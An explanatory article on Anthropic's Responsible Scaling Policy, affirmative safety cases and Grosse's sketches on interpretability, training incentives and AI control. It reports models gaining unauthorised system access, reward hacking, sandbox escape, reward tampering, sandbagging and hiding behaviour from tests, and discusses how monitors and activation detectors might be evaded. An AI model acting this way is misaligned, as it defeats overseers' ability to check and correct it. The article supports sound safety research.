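# Anthropic's safety case sketches and the affirmative case in its Responsible Scaling Policy

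## What Anthropic's policy means by an affirmative case

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, has published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023. The RSP is a voluntary framework for managing the risk that the company's models contribute to a catastrophe. Much of the early policy concerned testing whether a model could do certain dangerous things and strengthening safeguards if it could. Anthropic also expected that, for sufficiently capable models, finding no dangerous capabilities in tests would no longer be enough, and it would have to argue positively that the model was safe. It calls such an argument an affirmative case. In November 2024 the Anthropic researcher Roger Grosse published three sketches of what an affirmative case might contain, and since 2025 the company has published such arguments for deployed models.

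The affirmative case derives from the safety case, which engineers in nuclear power, aviation and rail have written for decades. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For example, a reactor operator's report that an inspection found no cracks is only a test result. In a safety case, the operator would also have to explain why the inspection would have caught any crack that mattered, and why the reactor would stay safe with the cracks the inspection could have missed. For AI, a test result falls even further short of a safety case, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic (2023) warned in the first version of its policy that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) might conceal its abilities from the people testing it.

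### AI Safety Levels and the first version

Anthropic organised version 1.0 around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for American laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. The models of the time, including Claude 2, were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level required measures for protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and further measures for deploying the model. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it did not have the measures its models' level required.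 It left ASL-4 undefined because nobody had yet built such a system, but promised to define it by the time it reached ASL-3.

At ASL-3, the evidence of safety was mostly failed attempts to get a model to do something dangerous. To test for dangerous autonomy, Anthropic listed five sample tasks, including planting a backdoor in an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks would trigger the higher level. Before deployment, world-class experts had to attack the system (red-teaming) and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it.

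Under the heading "Early Thoughts on ASL-4 and Higher", Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 would instead require an "affirmative case" showing that "our models will not autonomously attempt to strategically undermine our safety measures", nor cause a large-scale catastrophe. It wrote that supporting this case would require advances in the science of interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), alignment training and evaluation. Elsewhere in the document, it conceded that affirmative evidence of a model's safety "is generally not possible today".

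The 2023 wording is demanding because its first half concerns what a model will *attempt*, so a developer could not meet it through good containment alone. Later versions call for claims that good containment could help establish.

### Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports

A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, changed what the levels meant. An ASL now referred only to a group of safeguards, whereas people had previously also spoken of "ASL-3 models". The policy introduced capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a model would need the next group of safeguards. Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance, arguing that predefined tests might miss new risks or trigger too early. The first version had aimed for a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power between the test and the real danger. Anthropic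 dropped that figure because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise one.

Anthropic replaced fixed tests with assessment processes that rely on argument and take the form of two documents. The changelog describes these processes as "inspired by safety case methodologies".

In a Capability Report, Anthropic made an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from a threshold. It had to map the likely routes to harm and argue that it had not left out any that carried substantial risk. It had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the relevant skills, and show that the results reflected the model's ability rather than a flaw in the test. It also had to test versions of the model without safety training and try to match the best performance a realistic attacker could get. It then had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before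 the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not make this case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

A Safeguards Report made an affirmative case that the protections for a model past a threshold met the required standard. If that case failed, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further scaling. In both cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, made the decision and then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a role in Anthropic's governance.

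Version 2.0 also kept the idea from 2023 and attached it to a threshold for AI research. A model would cross this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate AI progress. For such a model, the company expected to need a "strong affirmative case (made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation)" about the risk of misaligned goals. It put off the details until its models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours.

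Claude Opus 4, launched in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, and its release shows how the reporting system worked in practice. Anthropic published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) with the launch. The relevant threshold concerned helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed it. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before, and Anthropic could no longer make the case that the threshold was far away. So it switched on the stronger protections while it continued to evaluate whether the model needed them.

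Anthropic argues that making such a weapon takes a long time and often involves at least one bottleneck step, so an attacker would typically need repeated help from the model. It therefore sees the main danger as a universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that reliably gets past the safeguards, rather than a trick that yields a single fact. To guard against this, Anthropic used classifiers, which are separate language models that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block harmful ones. It intended to catch what the classifiers missed through slower monitoring after the fact, payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, and rapid retraining of the classifiers. A table matches these measures to the seven criteria of the ASL-3 deployment standard, from threat modelling to the treatment of trusted users.

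This is recognisably a safety case, with a claim, criteria under the claim and measures under the criteria. Anthropic also discloses gaps: outside testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it could fix, and the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. The table gives no estimate of how much each layer contributes or how much risk remains when all of them are in place. Anthropic refers readers to a separate report for the fuller argument that the measures suffice. The case concerns human misuse, whereas an argument about the model's own goals has to treat the model itself as a potential adversary.

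### What AI R&D-4 required

The rule that governed this harder argument dates from March 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the company's AI research threshold in two. A model would reach AI R&D-4 once it could take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, and AI R&D-5 once it could dramatically increase the rate at which AI systems scale. The company estimated that the effective computing power behind the leading model had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, and it set AI R&D-5 at two years of such growth within one year, or roughly a thousandfold increase.

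For a model at AI R&D-4, Anthropic would need to meet the ASL-3 standard for security against theft. It would also develop an affirmative case that "identifies the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals" and "explains how we have mitigated these risks to acceptable levels". The case would describe, as relevant, evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment, mitigations such as monitoring, and Anthropic's overall reasoning.

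The 2025 wording is more concrete than the 2023 wording but in some respects weaker. It lists what the case should contain, but drops the word "strong" and the parenthesis about accountability. In 2023 Anthropic spoke of showing that its models would not attempt to undermine safety measures, while in 2025 it had to show only that it had reduced the most immediate risks to an acceptable level. The second claim could in principle hold for a closely supervised model with doubtful goals, even if the first did not.

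Anthropic set no figure for "acceptable" at AI R&D-4. It did not require ASL-4 security, which it reserved for AI R&D-5, and it did not list the ASL-3 deployment standard among the safeguards for AI R&D-4. The policy gave detailed criteria that a Safeguards Report had to meet for misuse and theft, but only the four headings above for misalignment. It did not explain how strong evidence under one heading might offset weak evidence under another.

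Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a minor May revision, removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3 security. In it, the company explained that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally came from AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" rather than from the theft of weights.

Anthropic never declared that a model had crossed AI R&D-4 while these versions were in force. In a February 2026 note on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) said that the model did not cross the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". The threshold was meant to determine when the company needed to make an argument, but applying it had become about as hard as making the argument. Because crossing was getting harder to rule out, Anthropic had promised to write sabotage risk reports for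 its stronger future models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

### The "strong argument" of version 3

Two weeks after that note, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the threshold. The new version is a complete rewrite built around a three-column table. The left column lists dangerous capabilities or uses, the middle column gives Anthropic's own plans, and the right column gives its recommendations for the whole industry. The recurring recommendation is that "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that some specified harm will not happen. Anthropic says it made the change because it cannot yet say in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need, and because it has found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It still uses ASLs to label its current protections.

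A strong argument is a standard of persuasion that the policy does not formally define. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good risk assessment. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate. Until such bodies exist, Anthropic's executives ordinarily judge the company's arguments.

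Anthropic does not commit to the industry recommendations in the right-hand column. It writes, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally." In the middle column, on misaligned AI, Anthropic promises to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk in periodic Risk Reports. It also *expects* to meet the standard of a strong argument, but does not guarantee it.

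A firmer obligation appears in an appendix on competitors. In the July 2026 text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it covers these situations:

- Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
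- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments of its own. It will then match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, again delaying if necessary.
- A competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

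A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. Dramatic acceleration means a doubled rate of progress, so if effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic added that a steady or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if Anthropic estimated that progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Under AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case upon the automation of one entry-level job. The binding duty now begins much later, and only under certain competitive conditions.

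### What the argument on misaligned AI should contain

The recommendation applies earlier than the binding duty. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, such that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. Anthropic thinks this description will first fit models used heavily inside AI companies, where they might influence the training of their successors or tamper with the evidence about their own safety. Unlike AI R&D-4, this trigger depends on how an organisation uses a model as well as what the model can do.

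For these systems, a developer should argue that they will commit no sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely. While the risk is merely plausible, Anthropic allows that the case may be simple and may lean heavily on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects some combination of four elements:

- limits on access, and review of code, so that models have few opportunities for sabotage;
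- tests showing that models lack the ability to commit irreversible sabotage, which would usually mean sabotage that nobody notices;
- monitoring or restriction of what models do inside the company;
- evidence that models have no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage their users.

These elements address different conditions for a disaster. To cause one this way, a model must be inclined, able and in a position to do it, and must escape notice long enough for the damage to become permanent. Completely ruling out any one of these conditions would be enough to rule out the disaster. In practice, a developer will have partial evidence on each. The policy says only that "some combination" is needed, and gives no other guidance on how much partial evidence makes a strong argument.

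At the higher threshold, where AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends the same measures to a greater degree. It also warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment while also being good at deception. A developer would have to examine carefully whether the models had manipulated much of its key evidence. This extends the 2023 worry about test results to the whole argument.

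### The dispute over abandoned commitments

The newsletter Obsolete in 2025 and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in 2026 accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. The successive versions of the policy support much of this accusation.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In version 2.1 of the policy, it withdrew the general commitment to define each level's tests before reaching the one below, saying that this added needless complexity because dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in discrete levels. Instead, it promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.1 did define two thresholds above those that called for ASL-3 safeguards, one for weapons and one for AI research. But Anthropic said only that more information on the ASL-4 standards for weapons risks would follow, and the policy still gave no more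 detail when Opus 4 came out under ASL-3 in May.

The larger reversal concerns the pause. Version 1.0 committed Anthropic to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, and that reasoning otherwise would invite a "race to the bottom". By 2026 the behaviour of other companies had become the main reason for loosening the commitment. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one pauses while the rest carry on with weak protections, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company presented this as preparation for a situation that had "not yet arisen".

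The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in version 2.0 extended this exception to cases where any developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements if it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3 based the policy on the same reasoning.

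Whether this amounts to bad faith depends partly on how one understood the policy. Anthropic always reserved the right to amend it, and made its changes openly and in advance. But it also told readers in 2023 to expect mostly incremental updates, and anyone who relied on the pause commitment was relying on something the company could withdraw before it became burdensome. The collective action argument has force if rivals would keep developing AI even if Anthropic paused, and if safety research at the frontier is worth more than the restraint it replaces. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing both.

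Version 3.4 leaves Anthropic with procedural duties when a careless rival is close behind, which is the case that worries critics most. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high, and goes ahead partly because others are imposing similar risks, it must explain how it compares with its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to secure regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in circumstances the appendix does not cover.

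## Two of the 2024 sketches: the model's internals and its training incentives

### A model that could subvert its own tests

Grosse published the sketches on Anthropic's alignment blog before the company had defined ASL-4. He wrote them from the point of view of an imaginary developer that wants to deploy a model at roughly that level. The model has set off the early-warning tests for at least one dangerous ability, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks. It has also set off tests for sabotage, so the developer cannot rule out that it can sandbag (deliberately underperform on a test) or defeat monitoring. The model may lack these abilities, and the developer may have no evidence that it has bad intentions. But the developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, and a model with these abilities could sabotage the tests that would normally reveal its abilities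 and intentions.

Grosse groups the possible sabotage into three threats, which he takes from a 2024 paper by Benton and colleagues:

- T1, sabotaging an organisation. A model that people use widely inside a company could cause a bad outcome over many separate interactions, for instance by inserting subtle software flaws or misreporting experiments. The developer must show that it can prevent such incidents well enough to keep the overall risk very low.
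- T2, hiding behaviour until deployment. A model that recognises a test could conceal an ability, or appear to have better motives than those that would drive it in real use. The developer must show that the model cannot do this.
- T3, undermining oversight. Developers use models to grade tests, interpret other models and watch for harmful outputs. A model in one of these jobs could skew the results so that the company deploys an unsafe model, perhaps a version of itself. The developer must show that the model will not do this.

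All the evidence in the sketches is hypothetical. Where the developer "finds" something, Grosse is supposing the result, and he assumed optimistically that the experiments would turn out well. The post gives his own opinions, not Anthropic's policies, commitments or plans. He does not set an acceptable level of risk or assign probabilities to the steps. He thinks none of the sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk", but he also thinks a problem that is hard to solve within one of them will probably be hard under any other strategy.

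In every sketch, the developer reads transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model was trying, and where possible fine-tunes the model on the test. It also compares models of several sizes, because a sudden drop in performance at a larger size could be a sign of sandbagging.

### Monitoring the model's internals

A language model processes text by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next. Interpretability researchers look for directions in these activations, called features, that appear to correspond to concepts. One way to find features is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of candidate features.

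In the interpretability sketch, the developer builds such a dictionary for every layer of the model. It then lists concepts related to sabotage, including deception, secret agendas and malign plans, and searches for matching features. A weaker model, which has triggered none of the sabotage tests, labels all the features. Researchers also record which features activate when they instruct or push the model to misbehave, then sort the candidates by hand. Features of moderate concern, such as deception, may be harmless in a single instance but suggest a problem if they activate often. Features of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan, should activate so rarely in harmless use that the developer can end the session whenever one does. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.

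The developer first claims (C1.1, covering T1 and T3) that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without activating these features and so triggering a detailed review. This requires only that harmful reasoning, if it happens consistently enough to cause a bad outcome, will very probably activate at least one of the features, whether or not they are the real units of the model's reasoning.

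The second claim, C1.2, covers T2 and states that the model cannot adjust its apparent abilities or motives to suit a test without the developer noticing. To support it, the developer finds features that track whether the model treats a statement as true. It then gives the model each test twice, once with a preamble describing a real, unmonitored conversation and once with one describing a pre-release test. Both times it steers the truth features, changing their activation so that the model behaves as if the preamble were true. A sandbagging model should score higher when it believes the conversation is real, but the developer finds no significant difference. The model also never misbehaves in the supposedly unmonitored version of a honeypot, a staged opportunity for misconduct.

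This test compares the model with itself, so the developer does not need to know the model's true ability in advance. But equal scores are informative only if the steering worked, because a model that believed neither preamble would also get the same score twice.

### Checking the detectors

The developer validates the features (V1.1) on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to be misaligned. The name comes from biology. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger, a safety researcher, traces the idea to an agenda he wrote with Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others. In the sketch, the developer uses three organisms that represent the most plausible forms of malign AI. Some features of concern activate every time an organism misbehaves and stay inactive in harmless situations. Switching them off prevents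 the misbehaviour, which suggests they help cause it.

A dictionary might still lack a feature for some rare kind of reasoning. To estimate how much data the dictionary needs (V1.2), the developer measures how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in a specific context. The developer also measures how often something must recur before the autoencoder learns a feature for it. If a backdoor took 200 examples and a feature took 20 repetitions, the autoencoder would need to be trained on at least a tenth of the model's original training data, and somewhat more to allow for chance. Grosse expects naturally arising misalignment to need more examples than a deliberate backdoor, so a dictionary large enough to capture the backdoor should capture the misalignment too.

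The developer observes when the truth features (V1.3) activate and checks that changing them alters the model's behaviour as a change in its beliefs would. It does both in settings close to those of the actual tests.

The last check (V1.4) tests the whole procedure with a red-blue game. A red team produces a model that misbehaves in a particular context, and a blue team tries to catch it by running all the steps above. The red team knows the procedure but not which features the blue team has chosen, and it must explain how the misbehavior could plausibly arise in training. In the sketch, the blue team wins every round.

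All of this depends on keeping the features out of training. If the developer rewarded the model for low readings on the deception feature, the developer could not tell whether a later low reading meant that the deception had gone or that the feature no longer tracked it. A feature left out of training remains an independent check on whether the training worked. Grosse concedes that this rule may exclude a useful training method, and that a weaker rule might be enough.

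Companies can also break such a rule by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that a fraction of the company's training runs had trained on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. Anthropic works hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. The company traced the error to several misconfigurations in its training software and added technical measures to make a repeat less likely. A safety case that relies on untouched features would need evidence from the training records that they were untouched.

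Grosse also concedes that the right features may not exist. A feature for harmful intent will probably activate when the model writes about a villain such as Voldemort, and it may be hard to tell fiction from a real plan. Representations may shift over a long conversation, so that features that worked at the start no longer detect the same reasoning. Steering may produce such unusual activations that the model detects something odd or behaves abnormally. When the developer has promised its customers privacy, its researchers cannot read the transcript to find out why a feature activated. Grosse considers this problem less serious because T1 and T3 mainly concern use inside the company.

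The red-blue game is the final support for the case, but Grosse is unsure whether the procedure passes if the red team wins once and the blue team then improves its methods and wins every later round. Model organisms are hard to make, so repeated rounds may only teach the blue team to catch the few kinds available. If real misalignment arises differently from misalignment in the organisms, the validation of the features and the game are both weaker evidence. Because both rely on this similarity, success in both adds less confidence than two independent successes would.

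### Later evidence on features and steering

Grosse assumed that a model that had received no training signal about the features could not work out how to change its own activations. He thought this would take abilities well beyond anything plausible, but said a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. Researchers have since tested how much control models have over their activations.

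Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported an early positive result in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. They showed models sentences with labels computed from the models' activations, and the models could then write a new sentence to match a given label. But Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, objected that a model could do this by imitating the wording of the examples. They had four open-weight models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, with only a score from their activations as feedback. Some settings gave statistically significant effects, but these were small and did not hold across models and datasets.

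A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested ten models on 42 measurements of their activations. When models chose their own sentences, one moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But the scores moved about as much when another model of similar competence wrote the sentences, so word choice could explain the result. With the sentence fixed, three of the ten models still showed some control, of up to two points. Baldelli and colleagues then tested eight models against six safety monitors, including one for deception. One model learned to raise a monitor's score, but none learned to lower one.

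Models do better when researchers name the concept. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) asked 25 open-weight models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about something such as bread. Every model could strengthen the concept in its activations, and most could reduce the concept to about the same level as when the prompt didn't mention it. With a 1% false alarm rate, simple detectors caught nearly every "think about" trial in most of the nine models examined. They caught only 5–21% of the "do not think about" trials.

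The low figure is weaker evidence against monitoring than it may seem. If a model isn't processing the concept of bread, the detector's low reading is correct. A model can copy a sentence without using the concept, but it would have to reason about sabotage to plan it. Kowalski and colleagues also tested harmless concepts rather than deception, and none of their models could confine a concept to a chosen layer. Still, nobody had trained these models to control their activations, and the ability grew during ordinary training in the two models that the researchers followed. In 2025 Anthropic reported some control over internal states in its Claude models too, though it called their introspective ability "highly unreliable and limited in scope". Grosse's assumption was therefore too strong for simple, named concepts. A developer would now have to measure this ability in its own model and show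 that the detectors still work on the reasoning that matters.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant later work for the steering test. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words a given activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later. During alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model could show malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed.

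This supports the premise of Grosse's second claim, that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour and that researchers can intervene on that recognition. If removing the representations exposes misconduct, the developer learns that the ordinary test was misleading, but if nothing changes, the developer may have missed some of the representations. Gurnee and colleagues call their lens imperfect, partly because it identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or piece of a word). Checking whether the model says it is being tested doesn't solve the problem either. In a July 2026 study, Anthropic selected its main cases from transcripts in which the model never said that it was in a test, and warned that this was "far from enough to confidently rule out subtler forms of evaluation awareness".

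The red-blue game also has a real counterpart. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a model about errors in the systems that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit them. They audited it using its training data, conversations with it and features from sparse autoencoders. The features revealed that the model's representation of the AI assistant had come to include knowledge of which answers the scoring systems favored. Conversation also helped, because when the model played both the user and the assistant, the simulated user sometimes disclosed things that the assistant would not. The audit shows that features can help uncover a hidden objective, but a test on one model doesn't show how often they would fail to.

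In a forum comment, Sam Marks, who worked on the audit, agreed with a colleague that sparse autoencoders are more like a clustering method than a way to find a model's "true representational directions". Grosse designed the sketch to hold even if this view is right. But if the developer can claim less about what features are, it has to rely more on the model organisms to show that the features work.

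### Checking what training rewards

The interpretability sketch is meant to catch a malign model, but leaves open whether the model is malign. Grosse would prefer to show directly that it is not, but knows of no promising way to do that in general. The incentives sketch therefore addresses one mechanism: a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, some of them deceptive, and later training might make the deceptive ones more common.

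The sketch covers only T3, undermining oversight. The developer wants a model it can trust to grade tests or monitor other models. These tasks don't seem to need long chains of action, so the developer can choose a model whose later training was simple. Grosse assumes this training was only reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model using a preference model that predicts which answers people would favour. The developer looks for strategic deception, meaning an attempt to give the user or the preference model a false belief because of what that belief will lead to.

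The argument has three background assumptions:

- A3.1: the developer has already shown, by other means, that the model was not coherently deceptive on grading and monitoring tasks before RLHF.
- A3.2: explicit reasoning in a scratchpad is at least as powerful as reasoning that leaves no readable trace. If training rewards hidden deceptive reasoning, it should therefore also reward deceptive reasoning in a scratchpad.
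- A3.3: any change that makes the model more deceptive in deployment will also make it more deceptive on the RLHF tasks.

For the experiment, the developer gives the model a secret scratchpad that the preference model never sees. The developer then uses fine-tuning and instructions to make the model deceive in 10% to 90% of cases, so that there are enough deceptive and honest samples to compare. A weaker model that has not triggered the T3 tests classifies each scratchpad as deceptive or honest. The developer finds that honest samples earn more reward on average.

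Some kinds of deception could score well even if deception scores poorly on average. Suppose honest answers score 5 points, nine-tenths of deceptive answers score 2 and the remaining tenth score 9. Deceptive answers then average only 2.7, but training would still favour the last group. So the developer clusters the deceptive scratchpads by content and finds that no cluster scores higher than the average honest cluster. Finally, it runs the RLHF training, and deception becomes steadily less common.

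The developer infers that RLHF does not reward deception in the scratchpad. A3.2 implies that RLHF does not reward hidden deception either, and A3.3 implies that deception does not increase in deployment. Since the model was not coherently deceptive to begin with, there is no reason to think it has become so.

The final measurement is less conclusive than Grosse suggests. A rare kind of deception that training rewards could grow while the other kinds shrank faster, so total deception would fall at first and rise only later. The developer would need to track each kind separately or train long enough to see the later rise.

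Grosse concedes other weaknesses. The scratchpad may not reflect the model's real reasoning, and fine-tuning the model to write deceptive scratchpads may make them less faithful. A model that was already coherently deceptive could avoid exploring the behaviour that training would reveal. RLHF might also encourage planning in general, which could turn into scheming in unfamiliar situations even if deception on the training tasks did not increase.

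The model might also keep a low rate of deception from its original training, say 1%, if RLHF neither rewards nor punishes it. Grosse suggests this may be tolerable in a grader, since it could change a test result by at most 1%. That reasoning is weaker for a monitor for rare disasters, because the 1% could include the few cases that matter.

A later result gives A3.2 some support. Anthropic reports, in its summary of *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, that monitoring both the reasoning and the outputs of current models prevented them from reasoning about malicious tasks undetected. The sketch, however, is about a more capable model.

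### Eighty flawed training environments

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on a kind of training that Grosse had left out. The experiment followed incidents that summer in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic suspected that flaws in the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning, known as training environments, had contributed. Some environments allow reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by fooling the scoring process instead of completing the task.

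Anthropic deliberately trained a model in its large Opus class on 80 real environments where monitoring had caught a model hacking the environment in a real training run, or where reviewers had found that hacking was possible. Anthropic then placed the model in scenarios where another language model simulated the results of every action. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. It would also tamper with its own reward function and, to satisfy a grader, give advice on building bioweapons.

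Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the test model as it was before this training and on several of the company's public models. None misbehaved as much as the test model did after the training. The earlier version is a good comparison because it had the same origins, but that comparison alone cannot separate the effect of flawed rewards from the effect of additional reinforcement learning. The public models help because they had also been through reinforcement learning, though they differ from the test model in other ways. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment, or even of the summer's incidents.

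Other work supports the link. Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned reward hacking in its production environments became misaligned more broadly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute) reported some of the same effect outside a company's production training.

The experiment supports Grosse's basic idea that developers can learn about a model's later conduct by studying what its training rewards. It also shows how A3.3 could hold and still mislead a developer. The hacking was a visible warning sign in training, but a developer that only counted hacked tasks would not have learned that the model would go on to attack other people's systems. To learn that, it would need to test the trained model in very different situations, as Anthropic did. Even then the motive may be unclear, since a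 model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) addresses this problem by giving models contrasting beliefs to measure how far they seek reward.

Grosse restricted the sketch to RLHF because he thought RLHF was more likely to prove harmless than reinforcement learning on long tasks such as programming. He expected the best deployed models to have gone through that second kind of training. The 80 environments came from Anthropic's real training work and produced the kind of model that an incentives argument is supposed to rule out. So even if all three assumptions held, the argument would cover a separately trained monitor but not the production model it watches.

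To extend the argument to the production model, a developer would have to vouch for the whole mix of training environments. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged over 10% of those in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. But human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments escaped detection. The developer would therefore need to estimate how many flawed environments remain and how much misalignment that number can cause. An experiment that trains a model only on flawed environments shows that they are dangerous, but not how few are enough to cause misalignment.

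## The control sketch and how the three arguments were meant to combine

### Assuming the worst about the model

With the interpretability sketch, a developer tries to catch a malign model. With the incentives sketch, it tries to show that one kind of training did not create one. In the control sketch, the developer makes no claim about the model's goals. It accepts that its most powerful model might be malign and strategically deceptive, and limits the harm such a model could do. Grosse takes this approach, AI control, from a 2024 paper by Greenblatt and colleagues. He explains it by splitting the risk into two factors:

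P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

In a control argument, the developer puts an upper limit on the last term, the probability of a catastrophe if the model is misaligned, rather than showing that misalignment is unlikely. If a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe at most 1% of the time, the overall risk from misalignment is at most 1%, however likely misalignment is.

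To set that limit, the developer works out how a malign model could cause a catastrophe, or corrupt the evidence about its own safety, in each setting where the company would use it. The developer then argues that the model could not do this without a high chance of being caught, either by a monitor that reads its outputs or in realistic staged tests before release. Grosse leaves the numbers blank, so the claim is that the model could not do serious harm with a probability above X% unless it also had a probability above Y% of exposing itself. A malign model might respond by behaving well indefinitely because any deviation would lead to a shutdown, which would count as a success in a control argument.

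Staged tests can miss a model that misbehaves only rarely. A model that misbehaves once in every 100,000 opportunities would have about a 1% chance of misbehaving in 1,000 tests, but would misbehave about ten times in a million real cases. Grosse concedes that a good enough limit might require a very large number of expensive simulations.

### What control leaves open

The developer must make a separate argument for each setting in which it uses the model. In the narrowest version of the sketch, it uses the model only for a short list of internal jobs, such as writing code and overseeing other models. A wider version adds vetted customers with a few valuable uses, such as pharmaceutical research. To open the model to the public, the developer would have to be confident that its monitor would catch any consequential malign act. Grosse concedes that these restrictions could reduce revenue and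 prevent very beneficial uses. The developer might also have to delay a release because its monitor was not accurate enough, even if it had essentially no evidence that the model was a threat.

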